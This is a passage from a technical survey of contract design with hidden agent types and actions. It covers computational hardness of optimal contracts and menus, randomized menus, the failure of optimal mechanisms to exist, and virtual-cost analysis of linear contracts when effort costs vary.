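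The length of the chains depends on ρ but not on the number of types T, so the profits no longer vanish as T grows. For ρ = 2, the principal can earn about 0.0000013 if some labelling satisfies every rule, and at most about 0.0000005 if every labelling breaks nearly all of them. So unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee half the optimum minus 0.0000001. In general, the extra loss can't shrink faster than exponentially as ρ grows. Linear contracts achieve an exponential rate, so an efficient algorithm could improve only the constants in the exponent.

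The same reduction shows that limiting the number of actions doesn't make the problem easy. For any given ρ, the number of labels is fixed, so the number of actions for each type is fixed too. Efficient algorithms can't guarantee a factor of ρ once the number of actions passes a threshold that rises with ρ. Castiglioni and colleagues leave open how good an approximation is possible below that threshold. When all types have the same costs and are equally likely, as in this reduction, linear contracts guarantee a factor of order log T for any fixed number of actions.

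### Menus with only four outcomes

Each of these reductions needs more outcomes as the graph grows. This is unavoidable for single contracts, because the best one is easy to find when there are few outcomes. But Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022) proved in *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently* that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best menu within any constant factor, even with four outcomes and a constant number of actions.

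They again use independent sets, this time in graphs where no vertex has more than k neighbours. For any constant factor, it is NP-hard to approximate the largest independent set within that factor if k is large enough.

With four outcomes, the types can't each have their own signal, so they share two worthless signals, A and B, and differ in how often they produce each one. The types are spread over a quarter circle, with type v at angle φᵥ. Type v's main action produces an outcome worth 1 with probability 1/4, signal A with probability (cos φᵥ)/4, and signal B with probability (sin φᵥ)/4. Otherwise it produces nothing.

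A contract can also point in a direction. If it pays M cos φ for A and M sin φ for B, type v's main action earns

(M/4) × cos(φᵥ − φ),

which is largest when the contract points exactly at the type. A single contract can point in only one direction, but a menu can offer a different direction to every type.

Each type v also has a chain of cheaper actions for each neighbour u. The first action in the chain costs about half as much as a main action, and it produces the valuable outcome and both signals exactly half as often as u's main action. Type v can therefore make a double deviation by choosing the contract meant for u and taking this action.

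Let Pᵥ and Pᵤ be the expected payments that the two types receive when each takes its own contract and its main action. The main action's cost is 1/4 − L units and the first chain action's cost is 1/8 − (L − 1) units, where L is a constant and a unit is now T^(−3) × 2^(−L). To deter the double deviation, the principal needs

Pᵥ − (1/4 − L units) ≥ Pᵤ/2 − (1/8 − (L − 1) units),

or Pᵥ ≥ Pᵤ/2 + 1/8 − 1 unit. Let v be whichever of the two neighbours receives less. Then Pᵤ is at least Pᵥ, so Pᵥ must be at least 1/4 − 2 units. The expected reward from a main action is 1/4, so the principal earns at most 2 units from type v, out of a possible L.

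Types that are not neighbours can also choose each other's contracts, but all their actions point in the wrong direction. With 1,000 types, adjacent arrows are 0.09 degrees apart, so an agent that takes the contract next to its own receives about one part in 800,000 less for the main action. This loss is enough to deter the agent, because the factor T^(−3) in the size of a unit keeps everything it could gain smaller still.

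As before, the types that earn the principal more than a few units form an independent set. If the largest independent set in one graph is a hundred times smaller than in another, the best profit is at least 12.5 times smaller. A larger gap between the graphs makes this profit ratio larger, with no upper limit, but requires a larger k and longer chains. The number of actions per type is therefore constant for any fixed ratio but grows with the ratio.

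The reduction also rules out an additive fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) unless P equals NP. A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) runs in polynomial time for any fixed accuracy δ, while the running time of an FPTAS must also be polynomial in 1/δ. The difference in profit between the two kinds of graph is a constant multiple of T^(−3), so an additive FPTAS with δ set below this difference could tell them apart in polynomial time.

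### Few types or few outcomes

If the number of types is small, trying every assignment of actions to types is fast enough. With three types and 100 actions, there are a million assignments, each needing one linear program. The best contract induces one of these assignments, and the program for that assignment finds a contract at least as cheap as the best one. A type that is indifferent under the new contract may switch actions, but only to one that the principal likes at least as much. The same method finds the best menu, using larger programs.

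For any fixed number of types, the running time is polynomial in the number of actions and outcomes, but it grows exponentially with the number of types.

When there are many types but few outcomes, the principal can search the possible payments instead. A contract is a point in a space with one dimension for each outcome. For each type and each pair of actions, the contracts that leave the type indifferent between the two actions form a flat surface. With T types and n actions, there are at most T × n(n − 1)/2 of these surfaces. They divide the space into regions, together with the m surfaces on which the payment for one of the m outcomes is zero.

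Within a region, no type changes its action, so the principal's profit changes linearly with the payments. The best contract in the region is therefore at a corner, where m of the surfaces meet. The principal can list all the corners, work out each type's response to each one, and choose the most profitable.

For the mixture of the original type and the double-cost type, the best single contract was (0, 0.5, 3.5). It lies at the corner where three surfaces meet:

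- the payment for a reward of 0 is zero
- the original type is indifferent between actions 2 and 3
- the double-cost type is indifferent between actions 1 and 2.

That problem has nine surfaces and so at most 84 corners. With 20 types, three actions and three outcomes, there are 63 surfaces and at most 39,711 corners, compared with about 3.5 billion assignments. But with 20 outcomes instead of three, the maximum number of corners rises to about 3.5 × 10^18, and trying the assignments is faster. Guruganesh and colleagues use whichever method is quicker for the problem at hand.

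Neither method helps when only the number of actions is small. The dominating-set problems have just five actions, but finding the best contract for them is still NP-hard.

### Short menus for few outcomes

A menu can contain a different contract for each of the T types, so it has mT payments, and the number of corners grows exponentially with T even when m is small. The exception is a task with two outcomes, where no menu earns more than the best single contract, so the principal only needs to find that contract.

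Castiglioni and colleagues show that, with more outcomes and rewards of at most 1, some short menu earns within δ of the optimum for any δ > 0. The number of different contracts in this menu depends only on δ and the number of outcomes m. The principal can therefore list the corners of the space of short menus. The search works as it did for a single contract, except that each type now chooses among all combinations of a contract and an action. This gives an additive PTAS for any constant number of outcomes.

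After a menu is shortened, the contract and action intended for a type may no longer be exactly optimal for it. Castiglioni and colleagues show that if each type can gain at most ε by switching, the principal can remove the incentive to switch while losing at most 2√ε.

One way to do so is to replace every contract p on the menu with

(1 − √ε) p + √ε r,

where r is the list of the principal's rewards. For any choice of contract and action, the agent's new utility equals its old utility plus √ε times the profit that the principal used to make from that choice. A switch could have raised the agent's old utility by at most ε. An agent that switches under the new menu therefore lowers the principal's old profit by at most ε/√ε = √ε, since otherwise the switch would make the agent worse off. The principal also gives up a share √ε of its profit, which costs at most another √ε. With ε = 0.0001,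 each new contract is 99% of the old one plus 1% of the reward, and the principal loses at most 0.02.

This algorithm is not practical. The bound on the number of different contracts is of order

((m/δ³) log(m/δ))^m.

For four outcomes and δ = 0.1, this is about 5 × 10^16, ignoring constants. A menu with a separate contract for each type would be much shorter for any realistic number of types. Still, the result shows that the hardness with four outcomes comes from problems where the optimal profit is so small that an additive loss of δ can exceed it.

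Short menus are more useful in a related model where the agent designs the contracts. In *Agent-Designed Contracts* (2024), a service provider whose actions are hidden offers a menu to a user whose type is hidden. The provider can find the best menu of k contracts in polynomial time for any constant k, even with many outcomes. This menu earns at least k/min(T, n) of what the best menu of any length earns, so a provider with 10 actions can get at least half of the optimum with five contracts. In the usual model, where the principal designs the contracts, finding the best menu is already hard for k = 1.

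### Where the boundary lies

The table shows what a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve for each class of contract, assuming P ≠ NP. "Few" means a constant number, with no limit on the other quantities.

| | Few types | Few outcomes | Few actions | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear contract** | optimal | optimal | optimal | optimal |
| **Single contract** | optimal | optimal | no constant factor | no factor of order T^(1−ε) |
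| **Menu** | optimal | optimal for two; additive PTAS for three or more; no constant factor for four or more | no constant factor | no constant factor |
| **Randomized menu** | nearly optimal | nearly optimal | nearly optimal | nearly optimal |

The entries in the first three rows compare each contract with the best of its own class. In the column for few actions, "no constant factor" means that for every constant factor, there is some fixed number of actions at which the problem is too hard to approximate within that factor.

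An additive PTAS can't exist for menus when the number of outcomes is unlimited. In the dominating-set problems, the two possible profit levels differ by about 0.00018 regardless of the graph's size, so an algorithm with a smaller additive loss would distinguish between them.

Castiglioni and colleagues left open whether the best menu is hard to compute with exactly three outcomes, and this appears to be still open in late 2026. Their reduction needs four outcomes because it uses two as signals to give each type a direction, plus the valuable outcome and the outcome in which nothing happens.

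The last row of the table differs from the others because lotteries over contracts remove the computational hardness. Restricting the types helps less. Castiglioni and colleagues showed in 2024 that most of the hardness remains when types differ only in their cost per unit of effort, although *Matching Tasks to Agents* (2026) cites an additive PTAS for that case.

All the hardness results concern the worst case. In a specific problem, a principal can bound its loss from using a linear contract by comparing the best one with the type-aware optimum, since both are easy to compute. With the original type and the double-cost type, the best linear contract earns 2.5 and the type-aware optimum is 2.75, so the principal knows, without finding the best menu, that the linear contract earns at least 90% of what any menu could.

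## Menus of randomized contracts

The hardness results for menus assume that each type gets one fixed contract. If the principal may offer each type a lottery over contracts instead, it can get as close as it likes to the best possible profit in polynomial time, with no limit on the number of types, actions or outcomes. Castiglioni and colleagues proved this in 2022 for the following procedure:

1. The principal publishes one lottery over contracts for each type.
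2. The agent reports a type, truthfully or not.
3. The principal draws a contract from the lottery for that type and shows it to the agent.
4. The agent chooses its action.

The agent must see which contract is drawn before it acts, so that it can choose different actions under different contracts. Otherwise only the average payments would matter to it, and the lottery would be equivalent to an ordinary contract. Guruganesh and colleagues point out that no other mechanism can earn the principal more than the best randomized menu, by a version of the revelation principle that Gan and colleagues proved.

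### How lotteries remove the hardness

For any contract p, it is easy to work out how type t would respond. Let Vₜ(p) be the type's resulting utility and Πₜ(p) the principal's profit from it. If the lottery for type t gives contract p the probability γₜ(p), the principal's problem is to

- maximise Σₜ μₜ Σₚ γₜ(p) Πₜ(p)
- subject to Σₚ γₜ(p) Vₜ(p) ≥ Σₚ γₛ(p) Vₜ(p) for every pair of types t and s
- with probabilities that sum to 1 for each type.

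The unknowns are the probabilities, and the objective and every constraint are linear in them, so this is a linear program. A menu of fixed contracts would have to set each probability to 0 or 1, and that restriction makes fixed menus hard to compute.

Each type's lottery needs at most one contract per action, because the principal can average the contracts that lead that type to take the same action. Suppose a lottery pays 2 or 4 for success with equal probability, and the type it is meant for works either way. Replacing both contracts with one that pays 3 leaves this type's average payment unchanged. Another type that can succeed for certain at a cost of 3.5 would gain 0.5 from the lottery when the payment is 4, but would gain nothing from a payment of 3. Averaging never makes lying about one's type more attractive, because under the lottery a type that lies could choose its action after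 seeing which contract was drawn. A menu for 20 types with three actions therefore needs at most 60 contracts.

Castiglioni and colleagues show that, for a small loss in profit, the principal can find these contracts by capping the payments and considering only the corners of the regions in which no type changes its action. The number of corners can be exponential in the size of the problem, and the resulting optimization program has an unknown for each combination of a type and a corner. But it has few constraints. With 20 types, 380 constraints deter lies and 20 make the probabilities sum to 1.

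Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. The dual has one unknown for each constraint of the original and one constraint for each unknown. Here it has 400 unknowns and an enormous number of constraints. The ellipsoid algorithm can solve it without listing the constraints. The algorithm needs only a separation oracle, a routine that takes proposed values for the unknowns and either finds a violated constraint or confirms that there is none.

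In the dual, each constraint against lying has a price. Let λₜₛ ≥ 0 be the price of the constraint that keeps type t from claiming to be type s. For each type t, the oracle looks for the contract p that maximises

μₜ Πₜ(p) + Σₛ λₜₛ Vₜ(p) − Σₛ λₛₜ Vₛ(p).

The first two terms are the value of offering p to type t, and the last is the penalty for tempting other types. Once the oracle fixes type t's action, the first two terms are linear in the payments. Each Vₛ is a maximum of linear functions, so subtracting it leaves a problem that another small linear program can solve. With 20 types and three actions, the oracle solves 60 of these programs, one for each pair of type and action. It doesn't have to go through the 3.5 billion assignments of actions to types, because the principal earns nothing from the other types' responses to p, which affect only the penalty.

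The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted loss of profit. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles log(1/ε).

### A menu that can always be improved

A best menu may not exist, so the principal may have to accept some loss. Castiglioni and colleagues prove this with an example that has three equally likely types and four outcomes, worth 1, 3/4, 0 and 0 to the principal. Each action leads to one outcome for certain. The table shows each type's cost of producing each outcome, with a dash where the type can't produce it.

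| | Outcome worth 1 | Outcome worth 3/4 | Worthless outcome X | Worthless outcome Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | free | – | free | – |
| Type 2 | free | free | – | free |
| Type 3 | – | 1/4 | free | – |

Types 1 and 2 will produce the best outcome without payment, and type 3 must be paid 1/4 to produce the outcome worth 3/4. But type 2 can claim to be type 3, produce that outcome at no cost to itself and keep the 1/4. To prevent this, the principal has to give type 2 a rent of 1/4.

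A payment of 1/4 for the best outcome would also attract type 1. The profits from the three types would then be 3/4, 3/4 and 1/2, an average of 2/3. A payment for Y would not attract type 1, which can't produce Y, but type 2 would then produce Y instead of something valuable. No menu of fixed contracts earns more than 2/3.

A lottery can pay type 2 through Y and still have it produce the best outcome nearly every time. With probability 3ε, type 2's contract pays 1/(12ε) for Y. Otherwise it pays nothing, and type 2 produces the best outcome. The expected payment is exactly 1/4, and types 1 and 3 gain nothing by claiming to be type 2. The average profit is

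(1 + (1 − 3ε − 1/4) + 1/2)/3 = 3/4 − ε.

The principal can always increase its profit by choosing a smaller ε, but the profit never reaches 3/4. If type 2 sometimes fails to produce the best outcome, the profit is less than 3/4. If type 2 always produces it, any rent must come from a payment for that outcome, which type 1 can also claim, so the profit is at most 2/3.

With ε = 0.01, the principal earns 0.74. It promises type 2 a 3% chance of a contract that pays about 8.3 for a worthless outcome, although no outcome is worth more than 1. When that contract comes up, the agent deliberately produces the worthless outcome, and the principal loses about 11 times its average profit per agent. Cutting ε to 0.001 raises the profit only to 0.749 but raises the promised payment to 83.

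In the conference version of the paper, Castiglioni and colleagues claimed that an optimal randomized menu always exists and can be found in polynomial time. They withdrew both claims after Jibang Wu and Haifeng Xu reported an error, and instead gave an algorithm that comes within ε of the limit.

### Which condition for an optimum fails

*Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems* (Kadan, Reny and Swinkels, 2017) gives general conditions under which an optimal mechanism exists, for one or more agents and for hidden actions, hidden types or both. It allows lotteries because optimal mechanisms often require them. Slides on this work (Kadan, Reny and Swinkels, 2012) list four key conditions, and the example without an optimum meets three of them.

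| Condition | In the example |
|---|---|
| The agent's utility and the principal's loss can't fall without limit | holds, because payments are never negative and costs and rewards are at most 1 |
| What outcomes reveal about types and actions doesn't change abruptly | holds, because there are finitely many types, actions and outcomes |
| Utility becomes ever more expensive to provide: u(w)/w approaches 0 as the payment w grows | fails, because the agent is risk-neutral |
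| The principal has a simple way to punish an outcome that contradicts the agent's report | holds, because it can pay 0 |

The slides also show why the third condition matters. Suppose the principal pays n with probability 1/n. As n grows, the probability of payment approaches 0, so in the limit the agent gets nothing. But a risk-neutral agent values the lottery at 1 for every n, so its utility drops from 1 to 0 in the limit, and the incentive disappears. An agent that values a payment w at √w values the lottery at √n/n, which is 0.1 for n = 100 and 0.01 for n = 10,000. Its utility approaches 0 as n grows, so there is no jump in the limit.

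Mirrlees had already found a case where no optimal contract exists, with a risk-averse agent whose type is known. In it, the principal threatens ever harsher punishments for ever rarer bad results (described in an earlier draft by Kadan, Reny and Swinkels, 2011). Limited liability rules out such punishments, but not ever larger and rarer rewards.

A cap on payments does, and it also limits the agent's utility, which is enough to meet the third condition. If the principal can't pay more than B, the lottery in the example has to pay out with probability 1/(4B), and it earns the principal 3/4 − 1/(12B). With a cap of 1, which is the value of the best outcome, the lottery earns 2/3, the same as a fixed menu. In this example, the lottery therefore helps only if the principal can promise to pay more than any outcome is worth.

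### Lotteries over linear contracts

A menu of fixed shares is no better than a single share, because every type picks the largest. Lotteries over shares can lead types to choose differently, since an agent may prefer a smaller share for certain to a small chance of a larger one. An example from Guruganesh and colleagues, with their parameter set to 0.1, has two equally likely types. Type 1 can produce an expected reward of 4 at a cost of 3.6, or do nothing. Type 2 can produce an expected reward of 0.5 at no cost, or 1 at a cost of 0.25.

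| Share α | Profit from type 1 | Profit from type 2 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

No single share earns the principal an average profit above 0.25. Suppose the principal instead offers a choice between a certain share of 0.5 and a lottery that gives a share of 0.9 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise. Type 2 gets 0.25 from the certain share and about 0.22 from the lottery, so it takes the certain share. Type 1 gets nothing from either and takes the lottery, again assuming that agents break ties in the principal's favor. The average profit rises to about 0.32.

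The best lotteries may include shares above 1, at which the principal pays out more than it receives. Guruganesh and colleagues found by computation that this can happen with two types and three actions. A simple example shows why. Type 1 can produce 1 for free or 2 at a cost of 0.6. Type 2 can idle, produce 2 at a cost of 1, or produce 20 at a cost of 20.

| Share α | Type 1's utility | Type 2's utility | Profit from type 1 | Profit from type 2 |
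|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 20 | −2 | −20 |

If the two types are equally likely and no share may exceed 1, the principal's best option is to offer everyone a share of 0.6, for an average profit of 0.8. It would rather give type 2 only 0.5, but type 2 would then claim to be type 1 unless compensated. If larger shares are allowed, the principal can compensate type 2 with a small chance of a share of 2, which is worth almost six times as much to type 2 as to type 1. It can offer type 1 a share of 0.6 with probability 90% and 0 otherwise, and offer type 2 a share of 0.5 with probability 99.1% and 2 otherwise. Neither type gains by lying, and the average profit is about 0.816.

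Guruganesh and colleagues compute menus of this kind with a much smaller linear program than the one for general contracts. Each lottery needs only the shares at which some type changes its action, plus 0 and one share larger than all of these. The size of that largest share is unknown, so the program uses a variable z for the share multiplied by its probability. Dividing z by the probability then gives the share, unless the solution has a positive z and a probability of zero. Such a solution describes a limit that actual menus can approach but not reach. In the last example, a 0.45% chance of a share of 3 works slightly better than a 0.9% chance of a share of 2.

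Guruganesh and colleagues construct problems with T types and 2T + 3 actions in which the best menu of lotteries over shares earns Ω(T) times as much as the best single share. Each type's lottery is a coin toss between a low share and a high one, and a type with a lower low share has a higher high share. Each type's utility jumps near its own two shares. Measured in the same units, each type gains 1.75 on average from its own lottery and 1.5 from any other, so it reports truthfully. At any single share, only a few types are near one of their jumps, and the principal earns little from the rest.

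With 100 types, the menu earns at least 20 times as much as the best single share, but the expected rewards in the construction span more than 400 orders of magnitude. The gap can't grow faster than the number of types, T, because the principal can always offer everyone the best share for the type that contributes most to its profit.

When a task can only succeed or fail, no fixed menu of contracts, linear or not, earns more than the best linear contract. A fixed menu can therefore also earn a factor of order T less than a randomized one.

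The construction behind both gaps uses many types and many actions. If each type has only one action that produces anything, Guruganesh and colleagues prove that lotteries over shares improve on the best single share by at most a constant factor. They leave open how the gap depends on the number of types or actions alone, and how much the principal loses if no share may exceed 1.

### Several agents competing for tasks

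*Matching Tasks to Agents* extends the analysis to a principal who must choose which agent to hire. Each agent privately knows its cost of effort and its chance of success. The agent that wins the task sees the payment for success before deciding whether to work.

With a single task, the optimal mechanism needs no lottery. An agent will work if the payment for success is at least its cost divided by its chance of success. This minimum is 0.5 for an agent with a cost of 0.1 and a 20% chance of success, and also for one with a cost of 0.4 and an 80% chance. The two respond identically to every offer, although the second is worth more to the principal. Types can therefore be ranked by their minimum payment alone, much as bidders are ranked in an auction.

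The principal converts each agent's report into a score that accounts for the chance of success and the information rents, and gives the task to the agent with the highest positive score. It can compute this mechanism in polynomial time for any number of agents. With N agents and T types each, the mechanism earns at least 1/(NT) of what the principal would earn if it knew the types, and it can't guarantee much more.

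With only one agent, the mechanism reduces to a single payment for success. The same reasoning applies to linear contracts when each type has one productive action, because the expected reward then replaces the chance of success. So in that case the constant factor in Guruganesh and colleagues' bound is 1, and the principal gains nothing from lotteries over shares.

With several tasks, an agent's types may rank differently for each task, so they may have no single order. An optimal mechanism may then not exist, even with two agents, two tasks and two types per agent. As in the three-type example, the principal can keep raising its profit by making certain assignments rarer and paying more for them. For a constant number of agents, an algorithm finds a mechanism that gives the principal at least a fraction 1 − ε of the limiting profit, again in time polynomial in the size of the problem and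 log(1/ε).

### Commitment, large payments and risk

Randomized menus require more commitment from the principal than fixed ones. In the three-type example with ε = 0.01, once the agent reports type 2, the principal would like to skip the lottery and offer the contract that pays nothing. An agent hired only once couldn't detect this, because it can't distinguish a 3% chance of a different contract from no chance. With a fixed menu, the agent can read the promised payments before it chooses. The models assume that the principal follows its published lotteries, so in practice the agent would need some way to check the draw.

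The principal must also be able to afford the payments. A principal that hires 1,000 agents in the example would expect to pay 8.3 about ten times, and would still earn 740 in total, compared with 667 from the best fixed menu. The same promise may not be credible from a principal that hires a single agent. The algorithm doesn't ensure modest payments, since the cap that Castiglioni and colleagues use grows with 1/ε and exponentially with the size of the problem. A principal with a limited budget could impose a lower cap and accept a lower profit. Kadan and colleagues are reluctant to assume a cap in general. They note that a chief executive can't receive more than the firm is worth, but that it is less obvious why the firm's value should have a known limit.

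Risk aversion weakens the case for rare, large payments much more. If type 2 values a payment w at √w, it values a guaranteed payment of 1/4 at 0.5. A payment made with 3% probability would have to be about 278 to be worth the same to type 2. The expected cost would then be 8.3 instead of 0.25, far more than the principal could gain.

Lotteries can also be useful when some types are more risk-averse than others. In another example from the slides by Kadan and colleagues, type 1 is risk-neutral and needs an average payment of 1 to take a job. The principal wants type 2, whose utility from a payment w is √w, to stay out. If the job pays 1 for certain, the principal must also pay type 2 1 to stay out. If the job instead pays 0 or 2 on a coin toss, type 1 is just as willing to take it, but type 2 values it the same as a certain 1/2 and will stay out for that amount. This moderate lottery therefore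 halves what the principal pays type 2.

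## Types that differ only in the cost of effort

Most of the hardness proofs so far rely on types that produce different outcomes from one another. Agents often differ more simply, only in their cost of effort. Alon and colleagues give the example of a brand that pays influencers for sponsored posts. Each influencer can put in more or less effort, and each one's cost per unit of effort is private.

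In this model, the type is a single number c, the agent's cost per unit of effort. Action i takes eᵢ units of effort, so it costs the agent c × eᵢ. It leads to outcome j with probability qᵢⱼ, which is the same for every type. The original type and the double-cost type from the three-action example fit this model, with c = 1 and c = 2.

If every action leads to a different outcome, the principal can tell from the outcome what the agent did. The principal is then buying a service from a seller whose cost is private, a problem that auction theory solved long ago for types that are a single number. Alon and colleagues asked how much of that solution still holds when the action is hidden.

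### Virtual cost

Suppose a principal wants a job done that takes one unit of effort and is worth 10, and that c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. If the principal raises its price a little to attract one more type, it also pays more to every cheaper type. Myerson's 1981 theory of auctions combines the two expenses into a virtual cost,

φ(c) = c + G(c)/g(c),

where G(c) is the probability that the agent's cost is at most c, and g is the density of costs. The first term is what the effort costs type c. The second is the additional information rent that goes to cheaper types.

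In this example φ(c) = 2c. The principal should hire only types whose virtual cost is below 10, so it offers a price of 5. Half of the types accept, and the principal earns 2.5 on average.

With several actions, let x(c) be the action that type c takes, and call x the rule. A type slightly cheaper than c could copy what c does and save a little on each unit of effort, so the principal has to leave it that saving. Adding up these savings from the costliest type downwards fixes every type's expected payment, up to a constant. The principal's expected profit is therefore the average over types of

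R − φ(c) × e,

where R and e are the expected reward and the effort of the action x(c), minus whatever utility the costliest type gets. Alon and colleagues show that this formula still holds when the action is hidden.

The formula suggests that the principal first pick, for each type, the action with the largest R − φ(c) × e, and then look for payments that make the agent follow this rule. If φ rises with c, the rule never assigns more effort to a type with a higher cost of effort. Such payments then always exist when the principal can see the action, which solves the problem, but they may not exist when the action is hidden.

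### A sensible rule that no payments can support

Under an incentive-compatible menu, a type with a higher cost of effort never works harder than a type with a lower cost. If it did, the two could swap contracts and actions, which would leave their combined payment unchanged and lower their combined cost. At least one of them would then gain from the swap, so the menu would not be incentive compatible.

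In auctions this condition is also sufficient. Alon and colleagues use the following task to show that with hidden actions it is not.

| Action | Effort | Reward to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Light work | 1 | 10 for certain |
| Medium work | 3 | 10 or 30, equally likely |
| Heavy work | 10 | 30 for certain |

The agent's cost per unit of effort is 1 or 4, with equal probability. A principal who could see the type would have both types do medium work, paying an expected 3 to the low-cost type and 12 to the high-cost type, and would earn 12.5 on average. Assigning both types the same effort passes the test from auction theory, but when the type is hidden, no payments can make both types do medium work.

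The contracts intended for the two types would have to pay the same average amount P for medium work, or both types would choose the better-paid one. The expensive type saves 8 by doing light work instead of medium work. To deter it from doing so, its contract must pay at most P − 8 for a reward of 10, and therefore at least P + 8 for a reward of 30. The cheap type can then take this contract and do heavy work, which pays it at least 8 more and raises its cost by only 7. This double deviation, in both contract and action, could not arise if the principal saw the action.

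With a fixed menu, the principal does best by paying the low-cost type 14 for heavy work, which brings a reward of 30, and the high-cost type 4 for light work, which brings a reward of 10. The principal earns 16 from the low-cost type and 6 from the high-cost type, an average of 11.

### A test for any rule

Comparing total costs reveals the same failure. Suppose the cheap type does heavy work, the expensive type does light work, and each tosses a coin to decide which of the two contracts to claim. Rewards of 10 and 30 are then equally likely under each contract, as they were when both types did medium work, so total expected payments are unchanged, whatever the contracts pay. But the total cost falls from 3 + 12 = 15 to 10 + 4 = 14, so at least one type must gain.

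Alon and colleagues prove that every rule that fails does so for a reason of this kind. Let λ(t, s, i) be the probability that type t claims to be type s and takes action i. These probabilities add up to 1 for each t. A rule can be implemented if and only if there are no such probabilities for which

- under each type's contract, every outcome j is as likely as the rule would make it: for every s, Σₜ Σᵢ λ(t, s, i) qᵢⱼ equals the probability of j when type s follows the rule
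- and the total cost Σₜ Σₛ Σᵢ λ(t, s, i) cₜeᵢ is lower than when every type follows the rule.

The proof uses linear programming duality. The payments that implement a rule are the solutions of a linear program, and if the program has no solution, its dual provides the λ's. With one type, the test reduces to the condition credited to Hermalin and Katz, that no mixture of other actions produces the same outcomes at lower cost. If the principal can observe the action, the test reduces to the requirement that effort never rises with cost.

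The test runs in time polynomial in the numbers of types, actions and outcomes. For a rule that passes, a similar program finds the cheapest payments. The frequency of each type affects how much the principal earns from a rule, but not whether the rule can be implemented.

### Few actions

The principal can now search for the best menu by trying every rule in which effort never rises with cost. The number of types taking each action determines such a rule, so there are far fewer rules than assignments of actions to types. With 20 types and three actions, there are 231 rules and 3.5 billion assignments. With 10 actions, there are about 10 million rules and 10^20 assignments.

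For any fixed number of actions, the number of rules and the running time are both polynomial in the number of types. The problem becomes hard once the number of actions can grow. When types can also differ in their outcome probabilities, the problem is NP-hard even with five actions.

If c can take any value in an interval, each possible rule divides the interval into at most n pieces, one for each action. Alon and colleagues show that only the types at the boundaries between pieces need to be checked. Each of these types must be willing to take the action on either side of its boundary. Testing a rule therefore takes no longer when there are infinitely many types than when there are finitely many.

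This search finds the best fixed menu, but a menu with lotteries can earn more. If the rewards in the example change to 20 and 35, and the expensive type's cost to 3, the best fixed menu earns 19.75. It pays the expensive type 3 for light work, which the cheap type could do at a cost of 1, so the cheap type needs a rent of 2. Inducing the cheap type to do heavy work would give it a rent of 4, more than the 2 it needs, because it must also prefer heavy work to medium work. A lottery can instead give it, with equal probability, a contract for heavy work with a rent of 4 or a contract for medium work with no rent. Its average rent is then 2, and the profit rises to 19.875.

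### Uniformly distributed costs

Myerson's method works when c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum, as Alon and colleagues proved with their duality test. Virtual cost φ(c) is then exactly 2c, so a set of deviations that lowered total cost would also lower total virtual cost. That cannot happen under the rule that maximises R − φ(c) × e.

The resulting contract is linear. If the principal offers half of the reward, the agent chooses the action that maximises R/2 − c × e. This is half of R − 2c × e, so the agent picks the action that Myerson's method prescribes. If the type with the highest cost of effort prefers to idle at this share, it gets no rent, and the profit reaches the upper bound given by the virtual-cost formula. In that case no menu can earn the principal more, even a menu of lotteries.

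In the original three-action example, the actions take 0, 1 and 2 units of effort, and the cost per unit, c, is known to be 1. If c is instead uniform between 0 and 10, a share of one half is optimal. Types with c below 1 take action 3, types with c between 1 and 2 take action 2, and the rest make no effort. The principal earns 0.5 on average, half of the maximum welfare.

Alon and colleagues left open whether the method also works for other distributions. *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty*, by the same three researchers and Yingkai Li, shows that it can fail. Its example has the same four actions, with efforts of 0, 1, 3 and 5.5 and rewards ten times as large. About 87% of agents have a cost below 1, and the rest are spread thinly between 1 and 10. Virtual cost jumps by 39 at c = 1, because hiring a slightly costlier type means paying more to the 87%. Myerson's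 method therefore assigns medium work to every type between 1 and 4. As before, if a contract keeps a type near 4 from switching to light work, a type near 1 will prefer to take that contract and do heavy work.

The formula remains useful as a benchmark, because no menu can earn more than the average of the largest R − φ(c) × e.

### When uncertainty makes linear contracts good

If the principal knows the agent's type, the best linear contract may earn only 1/n of the optimum. The follow-up paper shows that this is an extreme case, and that a linear contract earns a constant share of welfare when the cost is uncertain enough.

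The condition it uses is about where welfare comes from. Let c_q be the cost that a fraction q of agents do not exceed, and suppose that agents with costs above c_q/α create at least a fraction η of total welfare. A linear contract with share α then earns at least

(1 − α) × η × q

of the welfare. For example, if agents who cost more than twice the median create half of the welfare, a share of one half earns at least 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or an eighth of the total.

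The proof, slightly simplified, uses profits on cheap types to cover the welfare of costly ones.

1. At share α, an agent with cost c maximises αR − c × e, which is α times R − (c/α) × e. It therefore acts as an agent with cost c/α would if that agent kept the whole reward. At a share of one half, an agent with a cost of 3 works as hard as one with a cost of 6 would for the full reward.
2. Let R be the expected reward that type c_q/α would produce if it kept everything. All agents with costs up to c_q produce at least R at share α, so the principal earns at least q(1 − α)R.
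3. No type costlier than c_q/α creates welfare above R. Together these types therefore add at most R to average welfare, and by assumption they add at least η times the total. So R is at least η times the total.

Whether the condition holds depends on the whole problem, not only on the spread of costs. If an agent's cost is uniformly distributed between 1 and 100, but only agents with costs barely above 1 can do anything worth paying for, the principal in effect faces a single known type, and linear contracts can again lose a factor of order n.

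The guarantees are better for particular distributions. Suppose costs start at zero and their density never rises, as with an exponential distribution. Then at least half of the agents with costs up to any given level have costs of at most half that level. If agents receive half of the reward, at least half as many therefore reach any given expected reward as would if they kept all of it. The principal keeps the other half of the reward, so it earns at least a quarter of the welfare.

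It also earns at least half of the optimal profit. With such a density, the virtual cost φ(c) is at least 2c, so at a share of one half every agent works at least as hard as under Myerson's method. By the same reasoning, a share of α earns at least a fraction 1 − α of the optimum whenever φ(c) is at least c/α for every type.

| Distribution of the cost per unit of effort | Share α | Factor against welfare | Factor against the best menu |
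|---|---|---|---|
| Density starts at 0 and never rises | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
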